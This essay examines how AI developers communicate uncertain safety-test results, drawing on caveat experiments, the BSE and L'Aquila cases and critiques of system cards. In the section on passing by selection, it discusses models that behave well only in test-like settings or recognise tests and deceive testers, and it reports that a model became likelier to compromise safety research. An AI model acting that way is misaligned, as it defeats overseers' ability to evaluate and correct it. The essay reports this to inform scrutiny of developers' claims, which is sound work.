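A writer whose sentence is likely to be misread can add a warning or reword the sentence. Calvin Isch and four colleagues compared these options in a 2026 experiment on a related mistake, which is mistaking correlation for causation. Silicon Canals reports that they recruited 1,105 American graduates and used real abstracts from leading social science journals. Some participants read the original abstract, which used causal language that the study could not justify. Others read the original with a note that the study could not establish a cause, or with that note and further criticism labelled as AI feedback. Another group read a version the researchers had rewritten without causal language.

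Although the note did poorly on one measure, it reduced agreement at least as much as rewriting did when the researchers asked readers directly whether the study provided causal evidence. Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026) quotes the paper's abstract, which gives effects of −0.4 for the note and −0.3 for the rewriting, with largely overlapping intervals. The average reader still leaned towards agreeing that the study provided causal evidence.

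The participants then summarised the study in their own words. The researchers gave the same texts to GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, and counted how many of its summaries contained a causal claim.

| What they read | People who claimed a cause | GPT-4.1 summaries that claimed a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71% | 99% |
| Original with a note | 64% | 42% |
| Original with a note and "AI" feedback | 59% | 30% |
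| Rewritten version | 50% | 90% |

The 7-point reduction with the note was not significant, with a rough interval from 2 points worse to 16 points better. Rewriting was clearly better than the note on this measure, by about 15 points (rough interval 6 to 24).

The second measure matters more for anyone who writes for journalists, because a journalist may understand the note and still write the sentence that the original suggested. Rewriting also has limits, since half the people who read the rewritten version added a causal claim it did not contain. No version clearly changed what people believed would happen if someone altered the supposed cause.

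Unlike people, GPT-4.1 responded much more to the note than to the rewriting, which had little effect. The experiment did not test the two together, but a text that both people and AI tools will summarise should probably have a carefully worded main sentence and an explicit statement of what the test cannot show.

### What admitting uncertainty costs

Many scientists and officials fear that the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments. In the first, 1,122 people read a figure about unemployment, tigers or global warming. Some read only the figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Others also read a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000") or a vague warning that the figure "could be somewhat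 higher or lower". All participants rated the figure and its source on seven-point scales.

| What came with the figure | How uncertain it seemed | Trust in the figure | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| A range | 4.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| A vague warning | 5.8 | 3.5 | 4.2 |

Across the first four experiments, the range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on trust in the source. The vague warning lowered trust in the figure by 0.55 and trust in the source by 0.21. People's prior views on migration, a divisive subject in Britain, made little difference to how they reacted to figures about it.

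The fifth experiment used a live article on the BBC News website. Some of its 1,531 participants read a version that gave the unemployment rate as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They noticed the uncertainty, but trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as other readers did. However, the participants already thought highly of the statisticians, and an AI company reporting on its own product may start with less goodwill.

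A popular compromise is to add only the word "estimated" or "around" to a number. In experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, this didn't reduce readers' trust, but it didn't make them think the number was less certain either.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries. They used an estimate that about 17 percent of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care for COVID-19, with a range of 10 to 34 percent. Giving the range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a vague warning lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague warning detectably reduced trust in the source, by 0.12 points. A second study, of 2,309 people in Britain, found no loss of trust from giving a range, whether the figures described current deaths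 or forecast future ones.

This may be partly because readers skim past ranges. In the British study, the number of current deaths seemed no more uncertain to people who saw a range than to people who saw none. Van der Bles and colleagues also found that doubling or halving a range made no clear difference to how uncertain the figure seemed, perhaps because readers did not know what counted as wide. A range that readers don't take in will not reduce their trust, but it will not inform them either, so they need a sentence explaining what each end would mean.

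Admitting uncertainty did not increase trust in either study by Kerr and colleagues, so a company should not expect candour to improve its reputation. The researchers advise communicators to give a range where they can and to avoid general remarks that a figure is uncertain.

Statements about the quality of evidence have a somewhat larger effect than ranges. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, showed 2,140 Americans an infographic about eye protection against COVID-19. Those told that the evidence was of "low" quality trusted it 0.25 standard deviations less than those told nothing about quality, and thought eye protection less effective. According to Holst and colleagues, people told nothing about quality tended to assume that it was high.

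An honest label should cause this drop in trust, because readers should have less faith in a weak finding. It would be more worrying if readers stopped believing the people who gave the warning. The evidence on this is reassuring for warnings that give a range and mixed for vague ones.

### How caveats get lost on the way to the news

Claims tend to get stronger as people pass them on, in specialist writing as well as in the press. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* compared diabetes guidelines, written by specialists for doctors, with the research they cited. In 27 percent of the statements, the guideline writers used stronger causal language than the original researchers had. In 35 percent of the recommendations, they went further than their own statements.

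Exaggeration often starts with the researchers. *Position* (2024), a paper on causal methods, cites a review of the 50 health studies shared most on social media in 2015. Expert reviewers judged the language too strong for the evidence in 34 percent of the studies and 48 percent of the media articles about them. Journalists added to the exaggeration, but much of it was already in the studies. An AI developer should therefore check its own summary and press release for overstated claims before blaming the news coverage.

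A hedging word can survive into a headline, as "potential" did in Help Net Security's headline about Astra, but one word gives limited protection against misreading. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) notes that general readers often struggle to distinguish a claim that one thing may cause another from a claim that the two are associated. A headline about the uncertainty itself is safer, as when Transformer reported that testers couldn't measure GPT-5.6.

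Editors shorten an article mostly by deleting, so a caveat is safer in the same sentence as the finding than in one of its own. If an editor cuts the second sentence of "The model gave no significant help. However, the trial was small", what remains is falsely reassuring. An editor would have to rewrite "The trial was too small to show whether the model helps" to remove its caveat. None of the experiments above tracked such sentences through a newsroom, so this advice is inferred from how editors cut and from Isch's finding that people retell a rewritten claim more accurately than one with a note.

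AI tools now do some of the shortening. Isch and his colleagues asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to summarise 100 articles each. According to Silicon Canals, when the models were asked for plain language at the level of a 13- or 14-year-old, their summaries made causal claims more often than the original abstracts did. When the researchers asked for caution instead, only 5 percent of the summaries on average contained such claims. *Narrative License*, a page from Isch's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, adds that models may describe the same paper differently depending on the user's attitudes. A journalist who asks a chatbot to simplify a system card should therefore ask it to keep the limits of each test, and compare the result with the original.

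### A procedure, with an example

Suppose a developer has tested whether its model helps beginners with a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in making a chemical weapon. Of 60 people who used the model, 12 completed the task, compared with 9 of 60 who had only the internet. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points lower with the model to about 19 points higher. The company's first draft reads:

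"In a controlled study of 120 participants, the model led to no statistically significant improvement in performance on a proxy task for chemical weapons production. As with any evaluation, this result is somewhat uncertain."

Many readers will take the first sentence to mean that the model is safe. The second is a vague warning that lowers trust without indicating how large the danger might be, and an editor will probably delete it. The following steps produce better wording.

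1. Open with the question that the test left unanswered, and put the main caveat in that sentence.
2. Give the bound as a number of people. The internet group succeeded 15 percent of the time, so a gain of 19 points would mean about 34 in 100. (This treats the 15 percent as exact.)
3. State what the developer is doing in the meantime and what would settle the question.
4. Delete the sentences one at a time, starting from the end, and check that what remains is still true and doesn't mislead.
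5. Write the headline too, because otherwise someone with less time will write it.
6. Try the text on a few people from outside the field.
7. Add the date and the version of the model.
8. Correct the text when the finding changes.

The company might then publish this:

"Trial leaves open whether AI model helps beginners with chemical weapons skills

"A trial in March 2026 was too small to show whether version 2 of our model helps beginners with laboratory work like that needed for a chemical weapon. Of the 60 beginners who used the model, 12 completed a harmless substitute task, compared with 9 of the 60 who had only the internet. The model may not help, or it may raise the number who succeed from about 15 in 100 to as many as 34. Until we know, we are keeping the safeguards that block requests for help with such work. We will repeat the trial with 600 people and publish the result by September."

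If an editor keeps only the first sentence, the reader still learns that the question is open. The larger trial is a real commitment because it would narrow the interval from about 28 points to about 12.

In the sixth step, the writer should first ask each person to retell the text in one sentence. In Isch's experiment, a direct question alone would have made the note look as good as the rewriting. The writer can then ask whether the trial showed that the model is safe, whether it showed that the model is dangerous, and what the company is doing about it.

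Five readers are enough to catch a common mistake. If 30 percent of the public would misread the text, the chance that at least one of five readers does so is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

But even if all five understand it, up to 45 percent of the public could still misread it. Holst and colleagues tested their summaries on about ten people over several rounds and still missed that their Norwegian translation left out why glasses might cause harm (a person who sees less well may fall). Only 14 percent of Norwegians correctly judged how certain the evidence on harm was, compared with 31 percent of Americans.

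The last step is easier if the original was honest. Suppose that 75 of 300 people complete the task with the model in the larger trial, against 45 of 300 without it. The interval now runs from about 4 to 16 points, so the model does help. The company should put a correction above the old text, leave the old text in place, and send the correction to every journalist who covered the first result:

"Update, September 2026: A larger trial found that the model helps beginners with this task. Of every 100 beginners, 25 succeeded with the model, compared with 15 without it. This replaces our result from March, which was inconclusive."

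Readers of the revised March statement already knew that the figure might be as high as 34 in 100, so they would see the update as answering an open question. Readers told of "no statistically significant uplift" in the first draft could reasonably suspect that the company had been wrong or had hidden something.

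## Judging whether a published statement is honest

Readers who suspect a developer of hiding something can seldom examine the model or repeat the test, so they usually have only the published statement to judge. A developer can give a false impression using only true sentences, so checking for false ones is not enough.

### How a true sentence misleads

In lectures in 1967, the philosopher Paul Grice explained how people communicate more than they literally say. Listeners assume that a speaker is trying to be helpful, which includes giving enough information and keeping to the point. If the literal words alone would be unhelpful, listeners fill in whatever would make them helpful. Grice called this added meaning an implicature. In one of his examples, a stranger tells a driver who has run out of petrol that there is a garage round the corner. The driver will reasonably assume that the garage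 is open, though the stranger hasn't said so.

"We found no evidence of danger" states only that somebody looked and found nothing. A reader who takes it as good news reasons roughly like this, usually without noticing:

1. The company is telling me this because it bears on whether the model is safe.
2. It bears on that only if the search could have found a danger.
3. The company knows I will assume so and hasn't warned me against it.
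4. So the search could have found a danger.

Each step is reasonable, but the conclusion would be false if the company had tested its model's hacking ability without giving it any hacking software.

Grice also noticed that speakers can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves. "We found no evidence of danger, but our test would probably have missed it" sounds odd but is consistent. Readers can therefore check whether a few extra words would have removed the false impression. If so, the developer could have added them. The examples in the table are invented.

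| Statement | What readers will assume | Words that would correct them |
|---|---|---|
| "We found no evidence of danger" | The search could have found it | "in four days, without the tools attackers use" |
| "The model refused all 300 harmful requests" | It would refuse what real criminals ask | "which were single questions with no attempt at disguise" |
| "Outside experts tested the model" | They had the time and access they needed | "for a quarter of the time they asked for" |

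In her 2012 book on lying and misleading, the philosopher Jennifer Saul argues that misleading someone with a true sentence is not in general morally better than lying. She imagines George, who wants to kill Frieda and knows that she has a severe peanut allergy. He cooks her dinner in peanut oil, and when she asks whether he put any peanuts in the meal, he truthfully answers that he didn't. Hardly anyone would think better of George for avoiding a lie. Saul makes an exception for some settings, such as a courtroom, where a trained questioner has the job of catching evasive answers, but someone who reads about a system card in a newspaper has no such help.

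### Answering for a misreading

George meant to deceive. A developer may not mean to, yet still know that many readers will misunderstand a sentence. It is less obvious whether the developer is then responsible for their mistake.

The case for holding the developer responsible for a misreading is that it chose the words, knows more about the test than anyone else, and could often prevent the mistake by adding a sentence. In the COVID-19 trial by Recchia and colleagues, more people were completely certain after reading a bare, true explanation of a test result than after reading a franker one. An organisation that knew this and still published the bare version would be accepting the extra errors. A company that would have rushed to correct an equally common misunderstanding that made its model look dangerous also has no good excuse for leaving a flattering one uncorrected.

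Somebody will misread almost any sentence, and developers don't write the headlines about their findings. A company held responsible for every misunderstanding might hedge until readers learned nothing, or stop publishing. Preventing one error can also cause another, because a warning that stops some people from treating a clean result as proof of safety may lead others to ignore the result.

These objections are reasons not to hold a developer responsible for every misreading, but it still seems fair to hold it responsible for one that is common, would affect a decision and is easy to prevent. By that standard, a developer should be held responsible for omitting that its testers lacked essential tools, but not for an editor removing a caveat from the middle of a clear sentence. "We didn't realise people would read it that way" is also a weak excuse from a large company, which could have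 found out by asking a handful of people.

### "It is safe to eat beef"

British officials made this kind of mistake over bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease), a fatal brain disease that vets identified in British cattle in 1986. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says*, the government told people for most of the next ten years that beef was safe and that it had "no evidence" of humans catching BSE. On 20 March 1996 ministers told Parliament that ten young people had developed a new form of human brain disease, probably because of BSE.

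Officials at first expected BSE to behave like scrapie, a similar sheep disease that isn't known to harm people. According to the *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000), from the public BSE inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips, the government did not conceal the growing evidence against this theory, but it never told the public that human infection had come to look more likely. Some officials also called beef safe without explaining that its safety depended on precautions, such as keeping potentially infectious parts of the cow out of food. The inquiry concluded that such wording gave people the impression that humans could not catch BSE. This false impression was a significant reason why people felt betrayed in 1996.

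One statement about BSE shows how narrow wording can mislead. After a cat developed a similar disease, people worried that BSE could spread in ways that scrapie could not. Sir Donald Acheson, the government's chief medical officer, could not calm that fear. The BSE inquiry found, in a passage quoted by The Telegraph, that he "avoided addressing it by limiting his statement to the safety of beef", which was likely to give false reassurance.

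The inquiry nevertheless cleared the government of lying, The Independent reported, but it criticised officials for keeping the disease quiet for the first six months. Phillips described the later failing as "a failure to give the public a balanced picture about risk". The finding fits Saul's distinction, since officials can avoid lying and still leave millions with a false belief.

Statements about AI can mislead in both of the ways the inquiry described. If a developer calls a dangerous model safe when only its safeguards make it acceptable, readers won't understand the danger of removing those safeguards. A developer can also repeat a sentence that remains true while the evidence changes. OpenAI risked misleading readers this way when it reused its "definitive evidence" sentence for GPT-5.

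### The commission in L'Aquila

In L'Aquila, Italy, the public heard an official's reassurance but little of the experts' doubts. Small tremors had shaken the town for months when a commission of experts met there on 31 March 2009 to assess the danger. According to the minutes, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said that a major earthquake was unlikely in the short term but could not be ruled out. On 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

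Residents heard a simpler message from Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, who told a television reporter that there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. Prosecutors argued that his reassurances persuaded people to sleep indoors on the night of the earthquake, according to Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*.

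In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each of them to six years in prison, two years more than the prosecutor had requested. The judge found the experts' assessment of the risk superficial and inadequate, according to Skeptical Inquirer's *Italian Court Acquits Six Convicted Seismologists* (2016). He also blamed them for taking a "conscious and uncritical" part in a "media operation" ordered by Guido Bertolaso, the head of the agency, according to Physics World. The scientists maintained that the problem was miscommunication, according to Physics Today's *Italian court clears seismologists of manslaughter charges* (2014).

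Appeal judges cleared the six scientists in November 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. A year later, Italy's highest court made the acquittals final and upheld his conviction, as reported in Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015). *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, from Italy's geophysics institute (INGV), reports the courts' conclusion that, for the scientists, "the crime did not exist".

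News coverage of the trial was also misleading. Mackinnon (2014), reporting the appeal for the news agency AFP, opens by saying that seven scientists who faced jail "for failing to predict" the earthquake had been cleared. Mackinnon then corrects both points. The original court had convicted the men of negligently downplaying the risk, and the appeal judges cleared only six. Nobody can predict earthquakes, so the opening made the prosecution look absurd, but the actual charge raised a serious question about reassuring the public.

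In the end, the courts held only one man criminally responsible, the one who had reassured the public. That doesn't mean the six scientists communicated well, because people can fail to correct a false impression without committing manslaughter. AI companies divide the work in the same way, with researchers writing a cautious system card and an executive giving the interviews. If the executive tells a reporter that the model is safe, most of the audience won't see the card's cautions. Researchers who know that the remark goes beyond their evidence can correct it in public, and if none of them does, readers can fairly ask why.

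### Making use of uncertainty

Neither the British officials nor the Italian scientists set out to make the evidence unclear, but some people do because an inconclusive result can be useful to them.

A company can test weakly so that it finds nothing, which social scientists call strategic ignorance. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that finding it would force the company to delay the release. A test that detects the ability 90 percent of the time has an 18 percent chance of causing a delay (0.2 × 0.9), but one that detects it 10 percent of the time has only a 2 percent chance. If either test finds nothing, the company can publish the same statement. The incentive to test weakly is smaller under rules that require evidence of safety, because a weak test is then not enough to clear the model.

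Outsiders can rarely prove that testers made a test weak on purpose, and carelessness produces the same result. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, cites some of Meta's tests of hacking ability as an example. When other researchers repeated them with better methods of drawing out the model's abilities, the success rate on one set of tasks rose from 5 to 100 percent. Stein-Perlman adds that the model did not have dangerous hacking abilities, but that Meta's tests had not given the company good reason to conclude that.

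Another tactic is to dwell on doubt to delay action. The tobacco industry is the standard example. In 1969 an executive at Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product", because it was the best way to compete with the evidence that smoking kills. In AI, a company could cite an inconclusive uplift trial as a reason to delay regulation, then decline to pay for a larger one. An opponent of AI could treat "cannot rule out" as grounds for a permanent ban and dismiss every later test.

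Honest and dishonest doubt can sound much the same, so readers need to look at what the doubter does next. Someone who wants an answer will name the evidence that would settle the matter and won't demand more once they have it. They will also apply the same standard to evidence they like. For example, a company that dismisses a 40-person trial suggesting danger shouldn't rely on a trial of the same size as evidence of safety.

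### Passing by selection

A developer can also keep changing a model until it passes. The blogger nostalgebraist raised this problem in 2025 after reading the system card for Anthropic's Claude 4 models. Anthropic had run the same tests on many snapshots (versions saved during training) and used the results to guide further training. The blogger argued that if a company keeps training until a snapshot passes enough tests and then releases it, the released model will pass whether or not the company has fixed the underlying fault. The model might have learned to behave well only in situations like the tests, or recognised the tests and deceived the testers.

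A calculation shows how much damage selection can do. Suppose a fault is present in every snapshot and the tests catch it 80 percent of the time. If luck decides each result independently, the chance that at least one of ten faulty snapshots passes is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the model has the fault. If the company tested one snapshot and it passed, the reader should lower that estimate to about 5 percent. If the company tried up to ten snapshots and released one that passed, the reader should lower it only to about 18 percent. The company could publish the same sentence, "the model passed our tests", in either case. The 18 percent figure is close to a worst case, because a test that misses a fault in one snapshot will often miss it in the next for the same reason, so extra attempts add less to the company's chance of getting a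 pass.

Two researchers who co-wrote Anthropic's alignment assessment, the part of the card that covers deception and similar behaviour, replied. One denied that the company had worked this way for Claude 4, saying that its testers had changed their methods in response to what they found, instead of rerunning a fixed set of tests, and had not put the model through many rounds of correction against the assessment. But the same researcher conceded that adaptive testing only postpones the problem, since a developer could also keep training until its best testers found nothing. The other said that Anthropic had accounted for which tests it had used in training, but had not kept any test entirely unused until the end.

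Nostalgebraist also asked whether Anthropic would have seen the same results if the model had been deceptive. If so, the results are no evidence against deception. The co-authors gave two reasons to think the results would have been different. They believed Claude Opus 4 could not yet fake good behaviour without leaving signs in its written reasoning. They also said that Anthropic had examined earlier snapshots and similar models, and that a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some point. Both arguments are sensible, but the first will weaken as models improve, and one co-author agreed that the company's methods would be insufficient for models able to deceive testers covertly.

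The same co-author explained that the assessment had never been meant to prove the model safe. They described their mood while helping to write it as "I feel nervous!" and thought readers who felt nervous had understood it. Anthropic's argument for safety was elsewhere in the card and rested on the model's limited abilities. This is a fair defence of the researchers' honesty, but it also suggests that the card did not make the assessment's purpose clear, because even a careful specialist read the assessment as an argument for releasing the model.

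### Whether the evidence supports the conclusion

In 2025, Stein-Perlman argued more broadly that the reports OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish on their models' dangerous abilities mostly do not support the companies' conclusions. In his view, the companies present test scores and then declare a model safe enough, without explaining why those scores show that it is.

His strongest examples are high scores with reassuring conclusions. OpenAI's o3 model did well on one of the four biology tests OpenAI published and matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three, yet OpenAI judged it to be below the "High" threshold without explaining why. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help with the crucial stages of making a weapon, but it gave scores on six multiple-choice tests with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic repeatedly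 said that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe.

Stein-Perlman also argued that the scores themselves were often too low. Anthropic reported 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some research tasks and 0.21 for the version before it, but METR had already got 0.51 from that earlier version on the same tasks. Google DeepMind raised its score on a test of AI research from about 0.15 to about 0.72 just by allowing the model several attempts. Stein-Perlman admits that he picked these cases because they were bad, so they show that large errors happen but not how common they are.

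An unsupported conclusion may still be true, as it was for Meta's model. The companies may also have unpublished evidence. Anthropic's researchers told nostalgebraist that they had learned a lot from informal experiments that were hard to document. A reader who trusts those researchers can give this some weight, but is then relying on trust where there should be published evidence. One commenter thought Stein-Perlman was naive to expect better, since companies have little reason to publish anything that hurts them, though outsiders can check some claims by testing the released models.

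By 2026, developers had answered part of the complaint. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic stated the score below which one of its tests would have ruled out automated research, so readers could see when the model passed that score. OpenAI described specific feats when it declared in September that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold.

Other parts of the complaint are still valid. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises a Norwegian research centre's review, which compared the 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Several of the strongest results depended on private test methods, large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic doesn't offer to customers, so outsiders could not reproduce them. The reviewers found similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

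They also found that the card's summary underplayed bad results. Tests by the UK's AISI, which Anthropic included in the card, showed that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, meaning to work against attempts to test its own behaviour. It had also become worse at handling conversations about self-harm. Anthropic disclosed all this, but according to Simula the presentation made the model look better than the evidence did. A journalist who read only the summary would have missed these results. This problem differs from the one Stein-Perlman raised, which was that evidence for the conclusion was missing.

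### Six questions for a published statement

In *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, Samadi (2026) proposes checking whether a developer's public claim is "proportionate to the evidence offered for it". His main example is OpenAI's rating of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as a "Medium" risk for persuasion. The model's voice conversations had counted as low risk, but its written arguments had "marginally" crossed into medium. People who repeated the rating could easily drop "marginally" and the distinction between voice and text.

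Samadi asks what the testers examined, what they compared it with, whether safeguards were in place, which rule turned the score into a rating, and what uncertainty remained. The questions below draw on his and on the criticisms by Stein-Perlman and nostalgebraist.

1. What will most readers conclude that the statement doesn't actually say?
2. Is the claim about the model itself, or about the model with its safeguards or other additions?
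3. If the truth were the opposite, could the developer have got the same result?
4. What result would have changed the developer's conclusion?
5. Could the developer have kept testing, training or asking until it got the answer it wanted?
6. Who outside the company has been able to check?

The table applies them to two statements from 2026. In February Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automated AI research, a negative finding. In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was "Critical" in cybersecurity.

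| Question | Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenAI on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstated conclusion | That tests showed the model fell short | Anything from a formality to near-certainty |
| 2. Object of the claim | The model, with three months of improvements to its tools | The model itself, before release |
| 3. Same result if the opposite were true? | Quite possibly, since "unlikely" in the staff survey covered any chance below 50 percent | Yes, the wording fits any probability |
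| 4. What would change it | A stated score on one test, but the conclusion survived when the model passed it | A written definition of "Critical", with no scores |
| 5. Room for selection | Yes, Anthropic went back only to the staff whose answers implied more risk | Little sign of it |
| 6. Outside check | METR, which agreed overall but corrected the survey count | None yet, though OpenAI promised to involve government agencies |

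Anthropic's statement openly admitted its greatest weakness, which was that the company could no longer cleanly rule the ability out. But its summary of the staff survey was misleading because it made staff sound surer than their answers showed. The main reason to accept the conclusion is that METR supported it on other evidence, and the survey deserves little weight.

OpenAI's statement contained almost nothing that readers could test, but it was not reassuring, and the company backed it by restricting its own work. Readers had no reason to call it dishonest. The right response was to ask for the results, which OpenAI described less than a month later.

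A bad answer to one question rarely proves dishonesty. Question 3 usually deserves the most attention, because a statement that the developer would have made anyway provides no evidence, however frank it sounds.

### Limits on candour

Developers sometimes have good reasons to leave things out. A working jailbreak, or a full account of how a model helped with a dangerous laboratory step, could help an attacker. But a developer can say that it left something out without revealing what. A statement such as "We have left out two results because they would help someone make a weapon; both increased our concern" is usually safe to publish, and it stops readers from assuming they have seen everything.

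California's SB 53, an advanced AI law enacted in September 2025, bans some misleading statements. Under Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, developers of the most advanced models may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage that risk. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety rules. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction,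 committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which applies to large developers and is at most $1 million per violation. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception to meet opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

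The phrase "false or misleading" suggests that a true statement can break the law, but the Act doesn't define "misleading". It is therefore unclear whether "we found no evidence of danger" would be misleading if the developer had barely looked. The good-faith exception might protect a company that hadn't thought about how people would read its statement, but it would be harder to claim if the company's own staff had warned that readers would misunderstand.

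Legal risk can also make companies say less. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk at all. This is plausible for interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary, but less so for formal reports, because SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new model. If they remove sensitive details, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. The penalty is also small for such companies, at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue per violation. Fear of private lawsuits may restrain them more, since a frank statement about a danger could be used as evidence after an accident.

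Critics can discourage candour by punishing the developer that reveals the most. Suppose two companies have equally good models, and each test has a 10 percent chance of finding a problem. A company that runs 20 independent tests and publishes all the results has an 88 percent chance of reporting at least one problem (1 − 0.9²⁰), compared with 19 percent for a company that runs and publishes only two. A journalist who judges the companies by how many problems they report will usually rank the one that tested more as worse.

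Something like this may already affect Anthropic, which several of the critics above single out. The Norwegian reviewers judged that it disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about contamination and about how its models compare with competitors', and the sevenfold increase is known because Anthropic published AISI's result. That doesn't excuse the reassuring headline, but a reader comparing developers should first check which tests each of them ran and published, and should treat the result of any missing test as unknown.
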